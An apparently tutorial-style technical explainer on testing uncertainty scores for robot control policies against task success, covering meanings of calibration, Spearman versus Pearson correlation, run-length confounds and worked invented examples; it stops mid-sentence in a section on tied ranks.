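# Testing uncertainty scores against task success in embodied AI: Spearman and Pearson correlation, their pitfalls, and calibration checks

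## Uncertainty scores, task success and two meanings of calibration

An uncertainty score for a robot is a number, computed from the robot's control model or its sensor data, that should be higher when the robot is more likely to fail. Without one, robots that learn from recorded demonstrations keep moving and give no warning when they encounter something new. With a score, they can stop or ask for help instead. In *Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation*, Yin, Bai and colleagues (2025) use one to choose between carrying out a plan, halting it and asking the user for clarification. "If the robot isn't sure what to do, it simply stops," the roboticist Ralf Römer says in the Technische Universität München's *"Self-reflective" robot recognizes its limitations* (2026), and a person then steps in to help.

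A common way to test an uncertainty score is to check whether tasks with higher scores have lower success rates. Even a clear correlation may not show whether the robot should go ahead with a particular attempt. Part of the confusion about what this test shows comes from the word "calibration", which roboticists use for at least two different things.

### One task, many runs

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) gave a robot arm three real-world tasks, including putting a bowl on a plate. The policy is the trained model that turns camera images and joint positions into movements. A policy that also takes an instruction in ordinary language is called a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Most VLAs start from a model that already handles images and text, and then learn from demonstrations of the task how to move.

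A run, also called a rollout or execution, is one attempt at the task. It ends when the bowl is on the plate or time runs out. A condition is one starting situation, defined by the positions of the bowl and plate and the pose of the arm. Repeated runs from the same condition can end differently, and this variation is called execution noise. Many policies choose their actions partly at random, and a tiny difference in how the gripper meets the rim can determine whether the bowl slips.

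Suppose the robot makes three runs from each of ten conditions, and 21 of the 30 succeed. The success rate for the task is 70%, but for the condition with the bowl near the edge of the table it may be only one in three. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) worked on a larger scale in simulation, with three runs from each of 50 conditions for each of ten household tasks. To compare the uncertainty score with success rates, both groups compute it from the first observation, before the arm moves.

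### Where the scores come from

Some uncertainty scores measure disagreement. Researchers train two or more policies on the same demonstrations and compare what each would do with the same observation. The policies should agree where the demonstrations clearly determine the behavior. Römer and colleagues' velocity-field disagreement is one such score. Because a second policy takes a lot of compute, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead measures disagreement among perturbed versions of a single trained model, which takes less.

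An uncertainty score can also come from a single policy. The policy generates many action sequences from one observation, and the score is the entropy of that set (roughly, how widely the sequences vary).

Some VLAs choose actions as discrete tokens, much as a language model chooses words, so their uncertainty can be computed from token probabilities. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the selected tokens and treat the result as confidence. Token entropy is computed from the same distributions. Many current VLAs instead use flow matching, which turns random noise into a continuous movement step by step. Such policies do not naturally provide action-token probabilities, as Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) note in *VLAConf*. Averaging uncertainty over a whole run can also be misleading. According to *Shifting Uncertainty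 to Critical Moments* (2026), successful runs can contain stretches of high entropy from harmless small adjustments, while a failing run can have low entropy at most steps and only a brief spike near the onset of failure.

Other scores measure distance from the training data. Keller and colleagues compare the policy's internal representation of a new observation with its representations of the training demonstrations. Their score is close to zero for a familiar observation and approaches one for an observation far from all the demonstrations. Yin and colleagues train one network to imitate a fixed, random network on known tasks. The imitation tends to be worse on unfamiliar tasks, so they use the size of its error as the score.

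If a multimodal chat model controls the agent, one can also ask it to give its confidence as a percentage. *Uncertainty in Action* (2025) studies this kind of score, called stated confidence.

The last family is learned failure predictors, which are classifiers trained on runs with known outcomes. Huang and colleagues describe one called SAFE, which takes a VLA's internal features as input. Such a predictor learns from failures directly, but collecting failed runs on a real robot can be expensive or unsafe. Methods in the other families can compute a raw score without failure data, but nothing in their construction guarantees that the score is related to failure, so researchers need to test whether it is.

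### Missing knowledge and built-in randomness

Much of this literature distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing training data, as when a robot has never seen a transparent bowl, and more of the right data reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that more data will not remove, as when demonstrators pick up the bowl by the left rim half the time and by the right rim the other half. Disagreement and distance scores are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, while the spread of one policy's actions mostly reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

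Epistemic scores often predict failure better than the other kind, but neither kind measures failure itself. A policy can still succeed when it meets something unfamiliar. When Keller and colleagues added mild noise to the camera images, the score for the wrist camera rose and success did not measurably fall. The disturbances that their scores detected best tended to reduce success more, with Spearman correlations of 0.75 to 0.79, but there were large exceptions. Among the disturbances that one score detected almost perfectly, some lowered success by less than 20 percentage points and others led to complete failure. Changes to the scene that the same score detected only moderately lowered success by about 40 points.

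A policy can also fail in familiar situations. Römer and colleagues warn that some situations may "look simple" but still be hard for the policy, for example because the contact between objects is complex.

Aleatoric uncertainty is also only loosely tied to the outcome. Two good ways to grasp a bowl produce a wide spread of actions and no failures, whereas randomness in whether a wet bowl slips produces many failures. A policy that makes the same wrong movement every time has a narrow spread and a success rate of zero. A label such as "epistemic" describes the kind of uncertainty a score is meant to measure, so whether the score tracks failure in a given robot has to be tested.

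### Three properties that a score can have

Three claims about an uncertainty score are easily confused. Association means that higher scores go with lower success. Discrimination means that failures score higher than successes. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success (ties count half, and 0.5 is chance). Calibration means that a stated probability matches the observed frequency, so about 80% of runs with a stated 80% chance of success succeed.

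Four invented runs of the bowl task are enough to show how these differ. Two runs succeed and two fail, and each run has three different scores.

| | Disagreement between two policies | Stated chance of failure | Constant chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (success) | 3 | 1% | 50% |
| Run 2 (success) | 4 | 2% | 50% |
| Run 3 (failure) | 2 | 3% | 50% |
| Run 4 (failure) | 9 | 4% | 50% |
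| Mean for failures / successes | 5.5 / 3.5 | 3.5% / 1.5% | 50% / 50% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected failures (2 observed) | not a probability | 0.1 | 2 |

The disagreement score is associated with failure on average, with a mean of 5.5 for failures and 3.5 for successes, but this difference is due to one extreme value, 9. When each failure is paired with each success, the failure has the higher score in two of the four pairs, which is no better than chance. A disagreement score of 9 also can't be checked for calibration, because it is not a probability.

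The stated chance of failure separates failures from successes perfectly, since it is higher for every failed run than for every successful one. As probabilities, however, the numbers are far too low. They add up to 0.1 expected failures in four runs, but two runs failed. If the percentages were right and the runs independent, two or more failures would occur in only about three of every thousand such sets of four.

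The constant 50% has the opposite fault. It matches the observed frequency exactly but doesn't help tell the runs apart. Four runs are too few to establish calibration in practice, and they serve here only to illustrate what the property means. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a constant prediction equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but carries no information about which predictions are more likely to be correct.

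An uncertainty score can rank errors well and still be poorly calibrated. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) tested a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move, using the disagreement among its several outputs to estimate uncertainty. At 100 steps ahead, the estimate ranked prediction errors very well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90 between uncertainty and error. Yet only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, where a calibrated estimate would cover 68%. Singh measured prediction error rather than task success, but models that assess their own work also combine useful ranking with poor calibration. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight multimodal models carry out tasks in simulated household scenes and report their confidence along the way. For every model and every type of judgment,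 confidence separated correct from incorrect judgments better than chance, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.93 over the pooled reports. But the models were generally overconfident. Even when they assessed a finished run, their expected calibration error, an average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 9% to 35%.

Which property matters depends on the decision. If a person has time to supervise five of the next fifty attempts, only the order of the scores counts, and Singh's kind of fault would do no harm. But a rule such as "do not start if the chance of dropping the bowl exceeds 5%" requires predicted probabilities that match how often the bowl is actually dropped.

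### Two meanings of "calibration"

Römer and colleagues measure what they call calibration with Spearman's rank correlation between each task's mean uncertainty and its success rate. Velocity-field disagreement reached 0.71 on SmolVLA, a small VLA. This was the best of the seven scores they compared, and they describe it as better calibrated than the others. But multiplying every uncertainty value by a thousand would leave the correlation at 0.71, because the ranks would not change, and the calculation uses no predicted probability of success. Keller and colleagues also use the term, as "task-level calibration", and add Pearson's correlation. They state in their limitations that this measures correlation with success "rather than calibrated failure probabilities".

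For Zollo and Zemel the word has the older, stricter meaning that weather forecasters would recognize. With C for the robot's reported confidence and Y = 1 for a successful run, a perfectly calibrated robot satisfies

P(Y = 1 | C = c) = c

for every confidence level c. Huang and colleagues use the word in the same way, and their method shows the difference nicely. It begins with a familiarity score that they themselves call uncalibrated, and only afterwards, with the help of runs labeled as successes or failures, do they convert it into a probability of success. Under the correlation usage, the raw score could already have counted as well calibrated.

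*Uncertainty in Language Models* (2024) defines another variant, "rank-calibration", which requires lower uncertainty to go with higher quality on average. This is close to the correlation usage, but the name makes clear that it concerns ranking. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) describe their estimator as better calibrated than an earlier one. One of their references is the variance across many versions of a model with slightly different weights. On a small test problem, the earlier method returned 1/46 of that variance, and theirs came within 1% of it. This comparison does not involve task success. Römer and colleagues also "calibrate" alarm thresholds on successful runs, using conformal prediction, so their paper uses the word in two senses.

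These usages are all valid, but a reader who confuses them will badly misjudge what a result supports. From here on, "calibrated" refers only to probabilities that match observed frequencies. Römer, Keller and their colleagues use "calibration" to mean a task-level correlation, with one point per task.

A useful uncertainty score goes up as success goes down, so its raw correlation with success is negative. The convention here is to reverse the sign, as Römer and Keller do in their tables, so that higher is always better. This gives −ρ for Spearman's correlation, which measures whether success falls steadily as uncertainty rises, and −r for Pearson's, which measures how close the relation is to a straight line. A value below zero means that the score tends to rise with success, as the entropy of sampled actions did on one of the three policies that Römer and colleagues tested, at −0.29. Yin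 and colleagues state their aim as maximizing Spearman's correlation between success rates and "uncertainty estimates", which taken literally would reward a score for rising with success, but their experiments describe the outputs as confidence values, for which the sign is right.

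## Turning robot runs into pairs of uncertainty and success

A single run can produce hundreds of camera images and movements, but a correlation needs two numbers for each data point: an uncertainty score and an outcome. Researchers must decide when to take the score, how to combine scores from different moments, what to count as success, and whether a point stands for a run, a condition or a task. These decisions can matter more than the choice of score. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) evaluated one score in two ways on the same 500 simulated runs. Over whole runs, the score separated failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. Over the first five planning steps, the AUROC was 0.54, hardly better than chance.

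The simplest choice is to take the score once, from the first observation. Every run has exactly one first observation, so the length of the run can't affect the score, and the robot can still decline to start. But the first image can't show anything that goes wrong later, such as a bowl slipping out of the gripper. Three runs from the same condition also get nearly the same score, even if one fails and two succeed, so it makes sense to pair the score with the condition's success rate rather than with each outcome.

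Scores and outcomes can also be averaged over several runs. Suppose a robot does ten tasks, each under ten conditions with three runs per condition. One point per run gives 300 points, each with an outcome of 0 or 1. One point per condition gives 100 points, with success rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. One point per task gives only ten points, but each success rate is much steadier because it rests on 30 runs. However, the task averages no longer show which conditions were hard. A task's average uncertainty can fit its success rate even if uncertainty was highest with the bowl in the middle of the table and the failures happened with the bowl near the edge.

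### Ten tasks and fifteen rounds of training

Römer and colleagues use the first observation and one point per task. Their ten tasks come from LIBERO-Long, a set of simulated household tasks with several stages, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it. A correlation requires tasks with different success rates, but after training on 30 other LIBERO tasks, the policies failed at all ten. The researchers therefore added demonstrations of three of the ten tasks to the initial training data to create differences in skill.

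The policy then goes through 15 rounds of further training. In each round it receives five new demonstrations, trains for another 4,000 steps on a mix of old and new data, and attempts every task 30 times from varying starting positions. The task's success rate is the share of successful runs. The task's uncertainty is the mean score over a pool of possible first observations. The new demonstrations are chosen at random. Other experiments in the paper use the uncertainty score to choose them, but that would interfere with this test because the tasks with the highest uncertainty would get the most new demonstrations.

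Each round yields ten pairs of numbers, which give a Spearman correlation (the main measure) and a Pearson correlation (a secondary one). The published figures are averages over the rounds, with standard deviations across three repetitions of the experiment.

The success rate comes from the first of two trained copies of the policy, whereas disagreement scores depend on both. Three tasks also had a head start, so a score that depended only on whether a task was one of those three would still correlate with success in the early rounds.

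### Velocity-field disagreement and its rivals

Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) compares copies of a flow-matching policy as they turn noise into a movement, here in ten small steps. At each step, each copy outputs a velocity, which determines how much each number in the half-finished movement changes. The "flow time" s runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished movement.

With two copies of the policy, the calculation goes as follows:

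1. Draw random noise and let the first copy turn it into a movement in the usual way.
2. At each of the ten steps, feed the same half-finished movement to the second copy as well, and take the squared distance between the two velocities.
3. Multiply each squared distance by s/(1 − s), add up the results and divide by ten.
4. Do the same with the second copy generating the movement, and average the two totals. Repeat with several noise samples and average again.

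As a formula, with v₁ and v₂ for the velocities of the two copies, xᵢ for the half-finished movement that copy i generates, and N = 10 steps:

VFD = (1/2N) · Σᵢ Σₛ [s/(1 − s)] · ‖v₁(xᵢ, s) − v₂(xᵢ, s)‖², averaged over noise samples

The weight s/(1 − s) is 0 at the first step, 1 halfway through and 9 at the last step, where s = 0.9. If the two velocities differed by the same amount at every step, the last step would supply 47% of the score. Late differences count for more because less noise remains to blur them. Römer and colleagues prove that, for exact velocity fields, the weighted differences add up to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' distributions of movements, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With trained networks and ten steps, the sum only approximates this divergence. The average divergence between copies is an approximate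 upper bound on epistemic uncertainty as information theory defines it.

The closest rival is generative uncertainty (GU), which compares only the finished movements and treats their distribution as Gaussian. Both copies start from the same noise. For each time step t and each action dimension d (the gripper opening, for instance), GU takes the variance between the copies, and then adds up the logarithms:

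GU = Σₜ Σ_d log(Var[a(t, d)] + 10⁻⁸)

The tiny constant avoids taking the logarithm of zero. With two copies, the variance is a multiple of the squared difference between their actions. Because of the logarithm, shrinking the difference in one dimension tenfold lowers GU by about 4.6, even if the difference was already too small to matter to the robot.

Among the other rival scores, Action-L2 is the average distance between movements generated by the two copies with independent noise, so it also reflects the ordinary spread of a single policy's movements. ACE is the entropy of one policy's sampled movements. DECU compares velocities at a single moment very near the end of the process. Entropy and Perplexity measure how well the language part of the policy predicts its own input. They don't require generating an action, and they apply directly only to SmolVLA.

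The table shows the correlations for VFD, GU and ACE on three policies: SmolVLA (550 million parameters), X-VLA (900 million) and FastWAM (6 billion), which builds on a video generator. Higher correlations are better.

| Policy | VFD: −ρ | VFD: −r | GU: −ρ | GU: −r | ACE: −ρ | ACE: −r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| X-VLA | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
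| FastWAM | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.20 |

VFD ranks first on every policy by both measures, though its lead over GU on X-VLA is small. On FastWAM its lead in −ρ is 0.17, only as large as VFD's standard deviation across the three repetitions. Comparing two copies doesn't always work well. Action-L2 reached a −ρ of 0.50 on SmolVLA and 0.33 on X-VLA, but −0.12 on FastWAM.

In a further test, Römer and colleagues changed only the wording of the instructions. They used five versions of each, from the original to increasingly loose rewordings, and measured success and uncertainty for the final SmolVLA policy. Of the scores they compared, VFD had the most consistent relation with success. This test is useful because the scenes stay the same, so a score can't do well just by tracking how familiar the objects are.

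But some rewordings also change what the robot should do. For example, "Put both the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in the basket" becomes "transfer the soup cans to the basket", which no longer mentions the sauce. A drop in success may reflect an ambiguous request rather than an unfamiliar one. The same problem appeared in Li and colleagues' experiments with a different set of rewordings. A language model had accepted 240 of them as equivalent to the originals, but one of the researchers judged that 78 of those changed the task.

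### What counts as success

In LIBERO, a run either succeeds or fails, but Römer and colleagues give partial credit on their real robot. Putting a Lego brick in a drawer has three phases (lift the brick, place it in the drawer, close the drawer), and a robot that leaves the drawer open still gets credit for the first two. Partial credit provides more information from a small number of runs because it distinguishes a near miss from a complete failure. But it can rank a less safe run higher, since a robot that lifts a bowl and drops it on the floor gets more credit than one that never touches the bowl.

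A yes-or-no outcome can label a whole run or individual moments within it. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) labels the whole run by whether the task was completed, so it needs no separate rules for when each task has gone wrong. But this labels the start of a failed run as a failure even if the robot was still doing everything right. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) instead estimates a failure onset. This is either the last time the robot drops the object or the time by which a set share of successful runs had reached a phase that the failed run never reaches, whichever comes first. Frames of failed runs from before the onset are left out of the detector's training.

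Automatic success checks can also be wrong. Valle, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots*, ran three VLAs in simulation on four tasks, with 500 scenes per task. They counted 908 successes. The simulator had wrongly passed another 79 runs, for example because the object was in the target position from the start. OpenVLA, one of the three models, had more false successes than real ones on two tasks, 23 to 15.

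The main purpose of that study was to assess the quality of robot runs as well as their success. Two engineers watched the 908 successful runs and rated each as high, medium or low quality, and a third settled disagreements. A high-quality pick-up is direct and stable, while a low-quality one may involve repeated drops. The ratings showed differences between models that were not visible in their success rates. On the pick-up task, π0 had 161 successes, of which 51 were high quality, while SpatialVLA had 191, of which 132 were high quality.

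Valle and colleagues then averaged each uncertainty score over the steps of a run and calculated its Spearman correlation with quality, separately for each model and task. As in the convention used here, a positive value means that lower uncertainty goes with better quality. The results varied a great deal, as two of their scores illustrate. The token score is one minus the average probability of the policy's preferred action tokens. The velocity score measures sudden changes in the commanded motion, as the average size of aₜ − 2aₜ₋₁ + aₜ₋₂, where aₜ is the action at step t. For SpatialVLA, the correlations were positive on all four tasks, ranging from 0.33 to 0.57 for the token score and from 0.29 to 0.61 for the velocity score. For π0, the token score's correlation ranged from 0.60 on one task to −0.66 on another.

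The correlation also depends on how quality is defined. In the task of moving one object near another, the engineers gave a low rating if the object ended up facing the wrong way, which the scores don't measure. Excluding those runs raised the velocity score's correlation for π0 from 0.13 to 0.24 but hardly changed it for SpatialVLA.

These correlations can't show whether an uncertainty score predicts failure, because the data include no failed runs. Suppose that high-, medium- and low-quality successes have uncertainty scores of 1, 2 and 3, and that every failed run has a score of 0. Uncertainty then correlates perfectly with quality among the successes, even though it is lower for every failed run than for any success.

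Something close to this happened in the study. Valle and colleagues compared failures with successes within each quality level, using the probability that a successful run has the higher score. One minus this probability is the AUROC for failure. The table below gives the results for π0, with AUROCs calculated from the paper's figures by averaging over the three quality levels, weighted by number of runs.

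| Task (successful runs) | Token score: correlation with quality | Token score: AUROC for failure | Velocity score: correlation with quality | Velocity score: AUROC for failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up (161) | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Move near (60) | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Put in (72) | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Put on (93) | −0.66 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

On the pick-up task, the velocity score correlated more strongly with quality (0.83) than the token score did, but it was barely better than chance at separating failures from successes. The token score predicted failure much better. The velocity score separated failures from high-quality successes with an AUROC of 0.90, but its AUROC for failures against low-quality successes was only 0.34, because the low-quality successes usually had higher uncertainty scores than the failures.

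The reason is that many failing robots got stuck early, and some never moved at all, perhaps because the policy hadn't found the object. A motionless arm makes no sudden changes, so its average score is low. Valle and colleagues suggest checking for minimal motion to catch such cases. In their study, the measure that separated failures best was based on progress toward the goal rather than on uncertainty. That is close to measuring success itself, and it requires position data that is available in a simulator but often not on a real robot.

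### Combining the steps of a run

As the frozen robots show, averaging uncertainty over time can mislead. An average can also hide a short but decisive burst of uncertainty. The maximum and the sum avoid that problem, but both tend to increase with the length of a run, and failed runs often last longer than successful ones. In many benchmarks, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, whereas a failing robot continues until time runs out.

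Three invented runs illustrate both problems. The successful run ends after five steps, and the failures time out after ten.

| Run | Score at each step | Mean | Maximum | Highest two-step mean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 | 2.4 | 3 | 2.5 | 12 |
| Failure with a spike | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.8 | 9 | 5 | 18 |
| Failure without warning | 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 25 |

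The mean ranks the failure with the spike as the least uncertain of the three runs, while the maximum and the highest two-step mean both rank it as the most uncertain. The sum is highest for the failure without warning, at about twice the value for the success, even though the scores in those two runs follow the same pattern and differ only in how long the run lasted.

*Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* measures the first problem on the ten LIBERO-Long tasks, using token entropy from OpenVLA. The mean over a run had an AUROC of 0.47, no better than chance, while the highest mean over any 70 consecutive steps reached 0.70. This sliding window also raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.22 on three other sets of LIBERO tasks. A plain maximum did worse than the mean, apparently because successful runs also contain brief, harmless spikes.

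Those comparisons do not control for run length, so part of the gain could come from failed runs having more windows to choose from. The plain maximum should also benefit from longer runs, but it did badly, so length is probably not the whole explanation.

Run length can have a large effect even on a score that is pure noise. In the 500 runs that Li and colleagues analyzed, the policy planned a new sequence of movements at each step, and the median was 13 steps for successes and 28 for failures. If the score were an independent random number at every step, one run of each length would give 41 numbers, and the largest would be equally likely to be any of them. It would fall in the longer run with probability 28/41, or 68%, so taking the maximum over each run would give this meaningless score an AUROC of 0.68. Summing positive random numbers over each run would give an even higher AUROC.

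The number of planning steps alone perfectly separated failures from successes. Li and colleagues tested four scores, each computed as the maximum of a sliding-window mean, then repeated the test using only the first five planning steps, which every run reached.

| Score | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, first five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement across reworded instructions | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Disagreement across altered images | 0.96 | 0.44 |
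| Disagreement across perturbed activations | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Inconsistency between successive plans | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Only 14 of these runs failed, so the low values in the last column are too imprecise to show that the scores are useless early on. The test was therefore repeated with a distracting mug in the scene, which produced 51 failures in 500 runs. Over the first five steps, disagreement across reworded instructions reached 0.60, with a 95% interval from 0.51 to 0.68. The other three scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.52.

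Using only a short opening segment removes the effect of run length, but it can't show whether a score becomes useful later. To test that, Li and colleagues use a method from medical statistics. At each step, they compare only the runs still in progress, using the scores up to that point, so all the runs compared have lasted equally long. By about the twelfth step, disagreement across perturbed activations and inconsistency between plans had become informative, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.79. The near-perfect results for whole runs therefore reflected some real signal, but they greatly overstated how well the scores could predict the outcome while the robot still had time to act. The late comparisons also have their own bias, because the quick successes have already dropped out and the remaining successes are mostly slow ones.

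This problem is common. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, replaced failure detectors with a clock that uses no information about the robot and raises an alarm once a run has lasted unusually long. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures that trigger an alarm and the share of successes that don't. On a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, the clock scored 0.97 and the existing detector FIPER scored 0.71. In a separate experiment with 816 new runs, they changed only the stopping rule. The clock scored 0.965 when runs stopped at success, but 0.50, which is chance, when every run lasted equally long.

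In *EgoOddball*, Li and colleagues also derive the best balanced accuracy that any rule based on length alone can reach:

½ · (1 + D)

Here D is the largest gap, at any point, between the share of successes that have ended and the share of failures that have. If 90% of successes but only 10% of failures end by step 20, and the gap is never larger, D is 0.8 and the limit is 0.9. The calculation needs only the lengths and outcomes of the runs, so it can be done before computing any uncertainty scores. In 21 of 25 published sets of runs, the limit was at least 0.76. In most of the other four, the robot kept going after it had succeeded.

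The SAFE detector's evaluation cuts all runs of a task to the length of the shortest. This removes the link between run length and success within that task, but not fully when several tasks are pooled. After such a cut on ten LIBERO tasks, elapsed time alone still had an AUROC of 0.59, because tasks with different cut-off lengths also had different failure rates.

A monitor can still legitimately use elapsed time, because a robot that has been trying for twice as long as usual may well be in trouble. But elapsed time is very easy to measure, so the useful comparison is between the uncertainty score and elapsed time on the same runs.

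## Why Spearman and Pearson correlations disagree

When researchers correlate tasks' mean uncertainty scores with their success rates, the choice of coefficient can change which score looks better. The choice seems to matter little in the results of Römer and colleagues, which are averages over 15 rounds of training. Velocity-field disagreement (VFD) came first by both coefficients, and on SmolVLA the two coefficients differed by at most 0.13 for any of the seven scores. Keller and colleagues repeated the experiment and also published results for the policy before the first round. In those results, VFD was slightly ahead of generative uncertainty (GU) by Spearman's coefficient, at 0.83 to 0.81, but well behind by Pearson's, at 0.75 to 0.89.

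### Both coefficients on five tasks

Pearson's r compares each task with the average task. With uᵢ for the uncertainty score of task i, pᵢ for its success rate, and ū and p̄ for the means:

r = Σ(uᵢ − ū)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of values, with the lowest value ranked 1. Tied values share the average of the ranks they occupy (de Winter, Gosling and Potter, 2016, *Comparing the Pearson and Spearman Correlation Coefficients Across Distributions and Sample Sizes*). If two tasks tie for the lowest score, each gets rank 1.5.

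Here are both calculations for five invented tasks, with a mean score of 6 and a mean success rate of 60%.

| Task | Score | Success | Score minus mean | Success minus mean | Product | Rank of score | Rank of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 90% | −4 | 30 | −120 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 70% | −2 | 10 | −20 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 80% | −1 | 20 | −20 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 7 | 40% | 1 | −20 | −20 | 4 | 2 |
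| E | 12 | 20% | 6 | −40 | −240 | 5 | 1 |

The products of the deviations add up to −420. The squared deviations add up to 58 for the scores and 3,400 for the success rates, so r = −420/√(58 × 3,400) = −0.95. The ranks have a mean of 3. The products of their deviations add up to −9, and their squared deviations add up to 10 for each variable, so ρ = −9/10 = −0.90. Therefore, −r is 0.95 and −ρ is 0.90.

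The two coefficients weigh the tasks differently. Task E contributes 240 of the 420 in Pearson's sum because it is far from the average in both columns. For Spearman's coefficient, E is only the task with the highest score, and the only ranking error is that B and C are in the wrong order.

### What each coefficient ignores

Spearman's ρ depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change under any increasing transformation. Squaring the five scores gives 4, 16, 25, 49 and 144, and −ρ stays at 0.90. Pearson's r stays the same only under a linear transformation, such as multiplying every score by 1,000 and adding 5. Squaring the scores lowers −r from 0.95 to 0.91, and taking their logarithms lowers it to 0.92. A published −r therefore depends on both the score and the scale used to express it, such as raw or logarithmic.

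Spearman correlation is guaranteed to stay the same under a strictly increasing transformation, such as a logarithm, only if the transformation is applied to the numbers being ranked, which here are task means. Suppose that task A has two starting observations with scores of 1 and 9, and task B has two with scores of 4. Task A has the higher mean, 5 against 4. But if the researcher takes logarithms of the individual scores before averaging, task B has the higher mean, 1.39 against 1.10. The tasks swap ranks, so ρ can change.

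Neither coefficient measures how much success falls. If the success rates in the table were 90%, 88%, 89%, 85% and 83%, the policy would be almost equally good at all five tasks, but −r would still be 0.95 and −ρ 0.90.

Both correlations also ignore the overall level of the scores, which can matter when the scores are used to make decisions. When Römer and colleagues use uncertainty to decide which demonstrations to collect, they pick a task with probability proportional to its mean score raised to a power. With a power of 1, two tasks with scores of 1 and 3 have a 25% and 75% chance of being picked. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither correlation, but the chances become 46% and 54%.

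### Curves, extreme scores and clusters

If scores and success rates followed a two-dimensional normal distribution, the Spearman and Pearson coefficients would differ by at most 0.018 in an infinitely large sample, based on a formula from de Winter and colleagues, so the choice between them would hardly matter. With ten tasks, the gap can be larger by chance or because of the shape of the data. The table below gives five invented examples with ten tasks each.

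| Ten invented tasks | −ρ | −r |
|---|---|---|
| Score doubles from task to task, success falls in equal steps | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Scores of 1 to 9 and one of 100, success falls in equal steps | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Nine tasks with no relation, and one with an extreme score that always fails | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Two clusters, with the order inside each exactly backward | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Two clusters in the right order, but seven tasks tie at zero success | 0.81 | 0.99 |

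In the first example, success falls from 95% to 5% as the scores rise from 1 to 512. The scores rank the results perfectly, but the points lie on a curve. Taking logarithms of the scores would straighten the curve and bring −r to 1.00 as well. A low −r can therefore result solely from the scale used for the scores.

A single extreme score can strengthen or weaken Pearson's correlation. In the second example, it weakens the correlation in data that would otherwise be perfectly linear. In the third, nine tasks have scores of 1 to 9 and success rates between 40% and 80%, and both correlations are exactly zero. Adding one task with a score of 50 and no successes raises −r to 0.81. The negated Spearman coefficient also rises, to 0.27, because each task has a large effect when there are only ten. But it would be the same if the extreme score were 10 or 10,000.

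De Winter and colleagues show the same contrast in a larger sample. They drew 200 points with an r of 0.231 and a ρ of 0.222, then tried thousands of positions for one additional point. Depending on its position, r ranged from 0.100 to 0.312, while ρ stayed between 0.204 and 0.233.

Using ranks only partly protects Spearman's coefficient from several outliers. *Robust Correlation Analyses* simulated data in which 10% of the points were outliers. Pearson's coefficient estimated the true correlation properly in 30% of the combinations of correlation strength and sample size, and Spearman's did so in 59%. "Skipped" correlations, which leave out points identified as outliers, did so in every combination. For robots, however, leaving out a point may mean discarding the one task on which the policy is very uncertain and always fails, and that task may matter most for safety.

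Clusters are more misleading because they can make a score look good by both measures. In the fourth example, three tasks have scores of 0.01 to 0.03 and success rates of 70% to 90%, while seven have scores of 0.91 to 0.97 and success rates of 0% to 6%. Within each group, success rises with uncertainty. This barely affects Pearson's coefficient, because nearly all the variation is between the groups, but it does affect Spearman's, because the order within the groups makes up a large part of the ranking.

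But the gap between the groups also strengthens Spearman's correlation. If the order inside both groups were random, −ρ would still average 0.64. *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* reports a similar simulation with 100 observations of two unrelated variables. Moving one added outlier further away kept raising Pearson's coefficient and did not affect Spearman's, but adding 100 outliers inflated both.

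### Ties put a ceiling on Spearman's coefficient

A policy that has never seen certain tasks will often fail at all of them, so their success rates tie at zero. Uncertainty scores are usually decimals that almost never tie exactly. This mismatch keeps the magnitude of Spearman's ρ below 1, even if the score correctly orders every pair of tasks with different success rates.

Suppose that seven of ten tasks have zero success and the other three have different success rates. The seven share ranks 1 to 7, so each gets rank 4, and the others get ranks 8, 9 and 10. The mean rank is 5.5. The squared deviations of the success ranks add up to

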